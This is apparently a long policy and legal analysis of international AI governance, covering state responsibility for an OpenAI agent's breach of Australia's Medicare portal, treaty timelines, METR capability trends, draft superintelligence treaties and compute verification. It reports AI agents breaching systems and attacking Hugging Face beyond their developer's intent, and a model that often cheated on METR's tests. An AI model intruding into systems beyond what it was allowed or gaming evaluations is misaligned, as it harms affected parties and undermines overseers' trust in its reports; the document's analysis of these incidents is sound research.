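The breach was probably not an act of the United States. OpenAI is a private company, and there is no public evidence that an American official ordered the research or controlled the agent. OpenAI said its models "took actions we did not intend". If a government agency had been running the agent, that excuse would probably fail, because a state is responsible for what its officials do even when they exceed their instructions.

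Unless the breach can be attributed to the United States, Australia also cannot easily claim that the United States violated its sovereignty, because the rule against such violations binds states. Even if an American agency had carried out the breach, governments would disagree about whether it broke that rule. France considers that a state can violate another's sovereignty by penetrating its computer systems without permission, while Britain does not accept that such a rule exists for cyberspace.

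Australia could instead argue that the United States failed to exercise due diligence. The harm was probably too small for the no-harm rule, which covers only significant harm, because the agent seems to have damaged nothing. The risk was also less obvious in June than after the Hugging Face attack a month later. The American government had been restricting the release of some frontier models since late May, which suggests it already saw a danger, but the restrictions did not stop companies from running agents internally.

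OpenAI's delay gives Australia a better argument. Albania lost in *Corfu Channel* because it knew of the danger and gave no warning. OpenAI stayed silent for at least 29 days after documenting the breach, but the company's silence does not count as the American government's. The United States would be at fault only if it knew and stayed silent, or if due diligence already required it to make companies report such breaches promptly. The due diligence argument would be stronger for a future incident, because governments now know that agents can cause such breaches.

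If Australia proved a breach, it could ask for an apology, assurances that the United States would prevent a repetition, and compensation for any loss it could prove. It could not take the case to the ICJ without American consent. Even if Australia won, the court might only declare that the United States had broken the law. In *Corfu Channel* the court also found that Britain had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping the minefield without permission, but awarded Albania nothing more than that finding.

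Australian law offers a more practical remedy. The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the broadcaster ABC, reports that a government taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke Australian law, though officials initially thought this unlikely. The government plans to pass an AI safety law in early 2027 and wants developers to be liable for what their autonomous agents do. Albanese also directed his public complaint at OpenAI. His protest would have been better evidence of a customary duty if he had accused the United States of breaking international law.

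### Custom and military AI

Customary law limits AI more clearly in war than outside it. The humanitarian rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to every army, even if its government has not joined the treaties that contain them. In 1996 the ICJ called the most basic of these rules "intransgressible". These duties bind the people who plan and order an attack, so a commander cannot shift them to software.

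It is less certain that customary law requires states to review new weapons. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States, India and Israel have not joined the protocol. The United States has reviewed its weapons since 1974, but as a matter of its own policy. Relatively few other governments are known to have a regular review procedure.

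The International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty to review weapons arguably applies to every state, because an army cannot obey the law without knowing what its weapons do. That reasoning is sound and especially strong for AI, since an update can change a weapon's behaviour after the review. But the practical need for reviews does not show that states generally carry them out from a sense of legal duty. A customary duty to review weapons is therefore doubtful, although using an untested weapon may still violate the duty to take precautions.

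### Is an AI custom forming?

Many governments now regulate civilian AI. The EU has the AI Act, South Korea has a general AI law, and China requires security assessments before companies release many generative AI services to the public. The United States has no general statute but has blocked or delayed releases. These measures have different aims, from consumer protection to political censorship, and do not establish a common rule. Governments also rarely say they adopted them because international law required it.

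A narrower rule, such as a duty to report serious AI incidents to other states, would have a better chance of qualifying as customary law. The Stubb–Støre declaration of September 2026 asked governments to share such reports. But its signatories were proposing the practice, which suggests they did not think the law already required it.

The United States and China would count as specially affected by any rule on frontier AI, because they are home to the leading developers. States exposed to the harm would count too, but a practice that both leading powers rejected would hardly be representative. If only one rejected it, the rule might still form, and that state could exempt itself as a persistent objector.

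American statements at the UN do not settle whether customary law already limits dangerous AI. The United States rejected international control of its companies, which is different from claiming a right to let them harm other countries. Objecting to a new AI rule also would not exempt it from a general no-harm rule that formed decades ago. Supporters of a customary duty therefore have a more promising argument if they apply that old rule to AI than if they try to prove a new one.

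### Sputnik and "instant custom"

Some lawyers cite outer space as evidence that custom can form quickly. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and no government protested when it passed overhead. In December 1963 the General Assembly unanimously declared outer space free for all states to explore and use. The lawyer Bin Cheng argued in 1965 that such a resolution could create "instant" custom if states voted for it believing it was law, even without earlier practice.

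The International Law Commission has since rejected that theory, and the history of space law can be explained without it. By the end of 1963 the two superpowers had launched well over a hundred satellites, and other states had accepted them. The custom formed quickly, but it was based on real practice. Both superpowers also wanted the rule, because each planned to fly satellites over the other.

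AI lacks these advantages. The American and Chinese resolutions on civilian AI, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote in 2024, contain no comparable rule, and the leading powers have not agreed on one since. Governments could track each other's satellites, but most of what happens inside an AI laboratory is secret, and secret conduct cannot help form custom. The rule in space also gave states a freedom, which others could accept by staying silent, whereas a limit on AI would require states to hold back and show that they did so out of legal duty. Even in space, governments soon turned to a treaty, opening the Outer Space Treaty for signature in January 1967, less than ten years after Sputnik.

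## Why law has come more slowly than AI

Customary law usually forms slowly, and governments write treaties partly to avoid the wait. Treaties on AI have lagged behind the technology too. The American lawyer Gary Marchant called this kind of lag the "pacing problem" in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). He argued that lawmakers write rules as if technology would stand still, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower at changing those rules. He wrote mainly about national law, where a majority can pass a rule that the minority dislikes. A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the lack of one may mean that governments were slow or that some of them refused.

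### How long the treaties took

The table shows the delay for four treaties and for the talks on autonomous weapons, up to December 2026.

| Treaty or talks | First talks | Text agreed | Time to agree a text | Time from text to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | 4 years 9 months | 2 months |
| NPT | 1958 (Irish proposal) | July 1968 | About 10 years | 20 months |
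| CTBT | January 1994 | September 1996 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years |
| Council of Europe AI convention | 2019 | May 2024 | About 5 years | Not in force after 2½ years |
| CCW talks on autonomous weapons | May 2014 | None | No treaty after 12½ years | – |

The start dates are partly a matter of choice. The Council of Europe dates its work to 2019, when it asked a committee to study whether an AI convention was feasible, but drafting began only in 2022. The CTBT would have taken 38 years if counted from the first test-ban talks in 1958, and the NPT three years if counted from the American and Soviet drafts of 1965.

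On either count, dozens of states wrote the AI convention about as quickly as three governments wrote the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The wait for the AI convention to enter into force has been longer. Only the EU had ratified it by 23 October 2026, and it cannot take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification, so the earliest possible date is 1 February 2027.

### What AI did in 27 months

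The best-known measure of how fast AI is improving comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. METR then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time a person would need. The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore do about half of the tasks that would take a person two hours, usually much faster than the person would.

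The AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024, 27 months before December 2026. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows in that time by a factor of 2^(27/*d*):

Doubling every seven months: 2^(27/7) ≈ 15

Doubling every four months: 2^(27/4) ≈ 110

If the best models could do ten-minute tasks when the convention opened, they would now be able to do tasks of about two and a half hours at the slower rate, or 18 hours at the faster one.

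The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper (Kwa et al., 2025), which measured the trend since 2019 and noted that it might have accelerated in 2024. The four-month figure is rounded down from 4.2 months, the doubling time since late 2024 that Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes to METR. Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). In January METR (2026) calculated an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024. That would mean growth of about 600-fold in 27 months, so small changes in the doubling time greatly change the result.

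METR's recent estimates are uncertain because the best models now solve most of its tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an example. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released fourteen months later, had one of about 12 hours. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The horizon would have doubled about every five months since o1 if the true value was 5 hours, and about every two months if it was 66.

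A model's measured horizon also depends on how METR scores the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, and its horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

Real work is also messier than a test. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses figures from inside two AI companies. Models reached an 80 per cent success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's trend are more than thirty times longer. His comparison is a good reason not to treat the horizon as a measure of what AI can do in an office, but a weaker reason to think progress has stopped. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports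 METR's November finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, though METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The range of 15-fold to 110-fold is therefore a projection from earlier trends. The AI convention's duties on human rights do not depend on how long a task an AI system can finish, so even a 110-fold increase would not make the convention outdated to the same degree. A treaty that set limits for the models of September 2024 would be much more outdated.

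### Slowness or refusal?

One way to tell whether slow procedure or states' refusal to be bound has delayed the law is to ask whether a faster procedure would have bound the states that matter most.

**Consensus bargaining.** After the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy," according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Negotiators had spent hours of the last night on a handful of words, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Their main problem, more than procedure, was that their governments had not decided what they wanted. The CCW's experts met for 30 days over three years, while the negotiators in Moscow in 1963 finished the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days because their governments had already decided.

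The consensus rule lets a state that refuses a treaty delay it for everyone else. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports that in 2021 the Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the rule to block changes. A diplomat quoted in CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said that in 2026 the military powers had again put many obstacles in the way of a protocol. Under majority voting, willing states might have had a treaty years ago. Russia and the United States would probably have stayed out, so the lack of a treaty binding them is due to their own refusal rather than the consensus rule.

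The AI convention is a clearer case of slow ratification. The EU took twenty months to ratify it, although it already had a law to implement it, and the European Parliament approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). North Macedonia signed in May 2026 and planned to analyse the convention before aligning its own laws with it, according to the news site Meta.mk.

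This work takes time, but governments decide how urgently to do it. In 1963 the US Senate held hearings on the Partial Test Ban Treaty and approved it within two months of its signing. Most signatories of the AI convention do not seem to oppose it but have given it a low priority, probably because it would change little in their own law and none of their rivals is waiting for them to join. The present US government, however, opposes international control of AI and may never ratify the convention its predecessor signed.

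**Definitions and thresholds go out of date.** The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (FLOP) to train it. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could now match a model that was just over the threshold in September 2024, 27 months ago, with about a tenth of the computing power (2^(27/8) is about 10), which is far below the threshold. The researchers' margin of error for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the saving could be anywhere from 4-fold to 42-fold.

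Legislators can solve much of this problem by letting another body change the threshold. The AI Act lets the European Commission do this, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set time. Treaties seldom give anyone such a power. Rebecca Crootof's *Jurisprudential Space Junk* (2019) compares treaties made obsolete by technology to dead satellites that stay in orbit.

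An early example is the ban on dropping explosives from balloons and similar craft, which governments adopted at The Hague in 1899 for five years. They renewed it in 1907 until the end of a third peace conference, which never met, so a few states are technically still bound by it. France, Germany and Russia had accepted the 1899 ban but did not sign the 1907 version, because by then armies expected to use aircraft. The eight-year delay had given governments time to find a use for the technology.

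Rules that define a forbidden purpose last longer than rules that list technologies. The NPT bans any nuclear explosive device, whatever its design, and its wording still works after 58 years. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention bans every toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, including chemicals nobody has yet invented. Such a rule is harder to write for AI because the same model can write medical software or attack a hospital's computers.

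Inspectors cannot count copies of an AI program as they counted missiles, and this would be true even if every government wanted a treaty. The difficulty can slow talks, or governments can use it as an excuse to refuse them. In 1963, negotiators could not agree on how to check for underground nuclear tests, so they left those out and concluded a treaty banning the rest. Governments that wanted an AI treaty could similarly start with a duty that is easier to check, such as reporting accidents that another country can also observe.

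Governments owned the first nuclear weapons programmes, but companies build most of the leading AI models and decide what outsiders learn about them. METR (2026) disclosed that its post on GPT-5.6 Sol needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff. Anthropic removed from the November report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers speed up. Negotiators who lack such evidence will find it harder to agree on limits, and governments would need national laws to apply those limits to companies.

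Private ownership slows a treaty but does not prevent one. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors visit private chemical plants, and chemical companies helped design the inspections. The American government also showed in the summer of 2026 that it can restrict the release of frontier models within weeks when it wants to.

**Some leading states do not want limits.** The United States rejects international control of its AI companies, and Russia sees no need for new rules on autonomous weapons. Matthijs Maas's *International Law Does Not Compute* (2019) warns that AI may not only create gaps in the law but also give powerful states stronger reasons to resist international law itself. No procedure or better-drafted text would remove those reasons. Refusal therefore explains most of the delay over autonomous weapons and frontier AI, while slow procedure explains most of the delay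 over the AI convention, which demands the least.

### Five months from Chernobyl to a treaty

The strongest evidence that treaties can be made quickly is the response to the worst nuclear accident in history, the explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. That July and August, government experts took about four weeks to draft a treaty on warning other countries of nuclear accidents. The IAEA's member states adopted it at a special session on 26 September, and it entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

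The convention covers accidents that release, or are likely to release, radioactive material that could cross a border and affect safety in another state. According to the IAEA, the state where the accident happens must report its time, place and nature, and other data needed to judge the danger. It must do so even if a private company runs the plant. The convention now has 136 parties, according to the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

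The treaty was concluded quickly partly because it required so little. A party must give a warning but does not have to close or change a reactor. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary, so the nuclear powers had no military reason to object. The Soviet Union also had a reason to agree, because its silence had damaged its reputation. Mikhail Gorbachev proposed an early-warning system in a televised speech in May.

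The negotiators could also start from non-binding guidelines that the IAEA had published in 1985 on what to report after such an accident. The treaty needed the consent of only three states to enter into force, and a state could consent by signing, without later ratification. Three did so on the day it opened for signature. The CTBT has not entered into force because its negotiators required 44 particular states to ratify it, and some still have not.

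Governments took much longer to agree on making the reactors themselves safer. They adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety in June 1994, and it entered into force in October 1996, more than ten years after the explosion. Its limits are weak, because it sets general duties and relies on states to review each other's reports. A disaster can produce a treaty in months, but the quick treaty in this case dealt with warnings, not with the dangerous activity itself.

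### Did the AI incidents of 2026 have the same effect?

Governments adopted a treaty five months after Chernobyl. By December 2026, five months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incidents of that summer had not led to a treaty. In response to them, twenty-two leaders and officials signed the Stubb–Støre declaration in September, the United States and China announced their incident channel about ten weeks after the attack, and António Guterres asked in November for a framework within a year.

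The simplest explanation is that the AI incidents caused far less harm than Chernobyl, which killed people and forced governments across Europe to restrict food. Neighbouring countries could also measure the fallout themselves, so hiding the next accident would be pointless. But Australia learned of the break-in at its Medicare portal only because OpenAI reported it, twelve weeks later. No AI agency existed to call a special session, and the country whose companies were involved opposed creating one, whereas the Soviet Union had supported a treaty.

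An AI treaty modelled on the Early Notification Convention would still be more realistic than most other proposals. It would require states to report serious incidents, including those at private companies, without restricting what they develop. The United States has already accepted something similar with China, so it might object less to such a duty than to an international regulator. But negotiators would first have to define a serious AI incident. The 1986 convention could rely on radiation crossing a border, whereas an intrusion may leave no visible damage.

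### Faster procedures and what they cost

Governments can also write a treaty so that it is easier to bring into force or amend. The AI convention uses the slowest amendment method, under which a change takes effect only after every party has accepted it. There are several quicker methods, but each requires states to give up some control over what binds them.

Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. The Early Notification Convention allows this from the day a state signs. A state can normally stop by announcing that it does not intend to join. The drawback is that a government may bind its country before parliament has agreed. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally for years but never ratified it. In 2014, arbitrators acting under that treaty ordered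 Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

States can adopt a framework convention first and leave the detailed rules to later protocols, as they did with the CCW. They also did this for the ozone layer. They adopted a framework convention in March 1985, when scientists were still arguing about the damage, and set limits on chemicals in the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. States give up little control, since each decides whether to join a protocol. That also makes the method unreliable, because a framework does not oblige anyone to agree on the next protocol.

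**Adjustments by vote.** The Montreal Protocol goes further by letting its parties speed up the phase-out of a chemical it already covers without ratifying anything. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes majorities of both developing and developed countries. The new timetable normally takes effect six months after formal notice and binds every party, including any that voted against it. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants, and the change took effect the following May.

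Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that dislikes an adjustment can only obey it or leave the treaty. Governments accepted this because they had already agreed to give up the chemicals, so a vote could change only how soon they had to do it. To add a new group of chemicals, they still need an amendment that each state ratifies. An AI treaty could divide its rules in the same way. States would first have to accept a compute threshold, which a vote could later lower, but a new kind of limit would require ratification.

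**Technical bodies and silent consent.** Shipping provides the best evidence that procedure alone can hold law back. Under the 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment took effect only if two thirds of the parties expressly accepted it. None of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 took effect, though few governments objected to them. Under a new convention adopted in 1974, a technical amendment takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant shipping do. After the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in March 1987, the UN maritime organisation's safety committee adopted new rules within thirteen months, and they took effect in October 1989.

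A state that objects to a shipping amendment in time is not bound by it. The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations give states a similar right, and the United States used it in July 2025 to reject amendments adopted the year before. Treating silence as consent therefore binds governments that are slow to act, but not those that object. It also shifts decisions from parliaments to specialists, who may be closer to the industry they regulate.

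**Changes to annexes.** The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its lists of chemicals in an annex that parties can change more easily than the treaty itself. The head of its agency has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and an executive council of 41 states then has 90 days to recommend accepting or rejecting it. If the council supports the change and no party objects in the next 90 days, it binds all parties 180 days later. The process takes up to 420 days, or about fourteen months. In that time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow fourfold if it doubled every seven months, and elevenfold if it doubled every four.

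Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single objection sends a proposal to change the lists of chemicals to the full conference of the parties. In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent, a type not on the lists, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding such agents, Russia objected and made its own proposal, and the conference adopted revised versions of both in November 2019. The changes took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. The convention had always banned the use of Novichok as a weapon, so the delay postponed only the duty to declare it and the inspections that come with listing.

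## Draft treaties for advanced AI, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers have drafted treaties that would limit how powerful an AI model may become, which the Council of Europe's convention does not do. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a worldwide cap on the compute used to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a much fuller draft in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears AI could cause human extinction, and they concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

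### What the 2025 draft would forbid

The draft bans artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model for that ability, and developers cannot reliably predict what a model will do before they train it. The draft therefore limits the compute used in training:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the state must report the run in advance and open the code and data to inspection. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both give written permission.
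- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

Developers could also train existing models further, using at most 10^23 FLOP. The main limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used for one of its models. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin for improvements in training methods.

The draft treaties' nuclear precedent for a numerical limit is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground tests at the equivalent of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. The precedent is discouraging because the treaty entered into force only in 1990, after years of argument over how to measure the size of an explosion.

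### Chips, factories and researchers

The draft measures computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored building. Running at full capacity, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone whose cluster stayed within the limit could hardly train a forbidden model unnoticed.

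States would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, and would then update the register at least every 90 days. The INF Treaty and START I required similar lists of missiles. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory until someone installed them, much as American inspectors watched the gates at Votkinsk. Inspectors, cameras and power meters inside the data centres would monitor what the chips were doing. The IAEA already monitors nuclear plants with cameras and seals.

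Better methods can make up for a lack of compute, so the draft also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. It also bans or controls work on more efficient AI chips and on training methods that spread a job across many small sites. Medical AI and other specialised uses stay legal.

Scher and colleagues compare this with the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person discovered it. To check compliance, foreign officials would interview researchers, track their employment and work as auditors inside some organisations. The precedent for tracking experts is a centre founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work.

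The research ban looks like the weakest part of the draft. Governments could monitor the perhaps 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, but around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and much of the knowledge is already public. According to the draft's own commentary, a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice.

### Two vetoes and a right to strike

An Executive Council would govern the agreement by consensus. At first its only members would be the United States and China. A technical body under a director-general would run the inspections. It could also change the compute limits immediately, but a change would need the council's approval to last more than thirty days. The nearest precedent is the IAEA, which has a director-general and a board of governors. But the IAEA's board can outvote any member, as it outvoted Russia and China on Iran.

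The draft provides for up to 20 "challenge inspections" a year in each country, the same number as the INF Treaty allowed at first, with access within 24 hours. The council's two members, China and the United States, must both approve each inspection, so a country suspected of a violation could block an inspection on its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

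The draft is much more permissive about force. If a state has "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence, it may sabotage computers, seize chips or bomb a data centre. The state should normally try sanctions and other peaceful measures first, but it does not need the council's approval. A government that could not get an inspection might therefore claim a right to bomb the site. A better draft would let each of the two powers inspect the other without asking for consent each time, as the INF Treaty did.

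The legal basis for these strikes is also doubtful. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a training run is not an armed attack. Parties could agree not to treat strikes on each other as aggression, but they could not waive the rights of a state outside the treaty. The draft's commentary cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent, but inspectors have been unable to check Iran's enriched uranium since then.

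States that stayed out of the treaty would need special permission to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. The NPT likewise restricts nuclear exports to places without safeguards. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does for its nuclear plants through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

A party could withdraw because of "extraordinary events", the phrase used in the NPT, but it would have to give twelve months' notice instead of the NPT's three. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment. The NPT has no such rule, and North Korea kept everything it had built when it withdrew. A state that left in order to build superintelligence would probably ignore the rule, but its refusal would give the other parties early warning.

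### Could inspectors check the chips?

Large data centres are hard to hide, because they need power lines, substations and cooling that satellites can see. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably detect sites with about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so hidden clusters are a realistic worry.

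By the draft's figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in about 12 days, less than the month in which the IAEA aims to detect a diversion of plutonium. The same cluster would need more than three years for a training run a hundred times larger. A medium-sized secret site could therefore break the rule quickly, but it would be dangerous only if much better training methods were available.

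Finding a data centre does not show what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 hardware measures and rates each as deployable now, near-term, in need of research, or speculative (nobody has a clear way to build it). The table gives the ratings for five ways of monitoring chips.

| Method | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Deployable now | Miss chips that owners run themselves |
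| Measuring electricity use | Deployable now for rough detection | Cannot tell AI training from, say, climate simulation |
| Software that recognises training from power and network patterns | Deployable now if the operator cooperates; near-term if it cheats | Nobody has tested it systematically against deliberate disguise |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Customers can split work among several companies |
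| Counters in the chip that record its operations | Needs research | No working prototype of a secure version |

The software in the third row recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but nobody in those tests tried to fool it. The H100 chip already has counters that record its operations, but its makers designed them to help engineers find faults, and an owner could tamper with them.

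Ansari finds that the measures a treaty would need most are the least mature: secure counters, mathematical proof of how someone trained a model, and controls that block forbidden work on a chip. He cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If chip companies had started in April 2026, the counters would come into general use between late 2031 and early 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make such controls harder to impose.

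He thinks it would be enough for tampering with the chips to leave evidence, as with the IAEA's seals, even if tampering could not be prevented. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in the data centres rather than wait for new chips, and would switch off any chips the inspectors could not check. They also suggest slowing the connections between chips, because training a model needs much faster connections than running a finished one (inference).

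Mauricio Baker's influential *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) was more hopeful. It concluded that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI treaties could be reduced to levels that states had managed in nuclear arms control. Governments would need secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a basic verification system that they could expand quickly. Neither was in place three years later. In late 2025 Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure chip controls, and Ansari's ratings are consistent with that. Baker's conclusion depended on these preparations, so their absence does not refute it, but the conclusion does not yet apply to a treaty signed today.

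### How would a limit end?

A treaty on frontier AI also needs terms for ending it, because most of its supporters want to resume development once doing so is safe. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of the treaties examined defines a success condition that would release all parties. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave early.

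To write such a condition, governments would have to agree on why they were limiting AI as well as on the limit. A government worried about extinction and one worried about unemployment might accept the same compute cap but disagree about when to lift it. Finke judges possible conditions by how accurately they reflect the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they leave to states and whether they have precedents. He gives accuracy the most weight.

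A fixed date for lifting a treaty's limits is easy to verify but is no evidence of safety. Progress in safety research is a more accurate test, but somebody has to judge it. In one experiment, recruited testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking an AI system's safeguards, and none of them got past the safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have lifted its limits too early. A period without accidents is also weak evidence, since models that are safe under the limits could become dangerous once the limits are lifted.

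Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw on four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. He kept the notice period short so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up.

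A four-month withdrawal period would also let a departing member build a new data centre before its obligations ended. The twelve-month period in the 2025 draft is safer for the states that stay. Finke's five-year term has a similar weakness, because a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and refuse an extension. The NPT avoided this by letting a majority decide on its extension.

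### An agreement with a clock

A pause creates a further problem over time if companies keep installing chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival states that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. One leads by six months. The other can advance through its own research and by learning from the leader, which helps less as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped.

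Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause. A follower that began cheating later would therefore have more chips and catch up faster. It would need 12 months if it began cheating at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began after a year, and 5.7 months if it began after two years. The visible gap between the two states would stay the same, but the leader would have less time to respond the longer the pause lasted.

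Suppose that Norland leads and Sudria follows. In Gan's main example, each state values a mutual pause at 2.5 and an open race at 1.0. A state that cheats and gets away with it receives 3.2. If the other state finds out in time, it restarts its own programme, and both are back in the race at 1.0. If the chance of timely discovery is *p*, cheating is worth

3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* = 3.2 − 2.2*p*

Cheating is no better than the pause once *p* is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. The monitoring needed to reach that figure costs more when inspectors have less time. With Gan's numbers, it costs each state about 10.3 divided by the number of months Sudria needs to catch up.

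| Months into the pause | Months Sudria needs to catch up | Cost of monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The pause is worthwhile while its net value is at least 1.0, the value of the race. Its value falls below that after 18.9 months, when Sudria's catch-up time drops below 6.9 months. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but neither state would sign it if monitoring cost twice as much. If both states also had to do the same amount of safety research, the pause would be more valuable and could last 25.5 months. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

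Gan chose the payoffs behind the 18.9-month figure for illustration and says that no evidence guides some of them, so the figure is not a forecast. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm, and it treats overtaking the paused leader as a decisive victory, although in the main example the leader would still reach the most advanced AI first after the pause ended.

The standard of success is also low. A 32 per cent chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable, but a state that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. A treaty on a technology that might kill everyone would need to make that chance of success much lower. By the same formula, if it were cut to 10 per cent, each state would lose 5.2 at the start, far more than the 1.5 it gains from the pause.

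Greater danger can make the agreement harder to enforce. Gan also replaces the assumed risks with those of the scenario behind his model, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then rather stay paused than race a rival that cheats, so its threat to restart is not credible. The agreement works only between month 6.1, when safety research has made a race less dangerous, and month 10.4.

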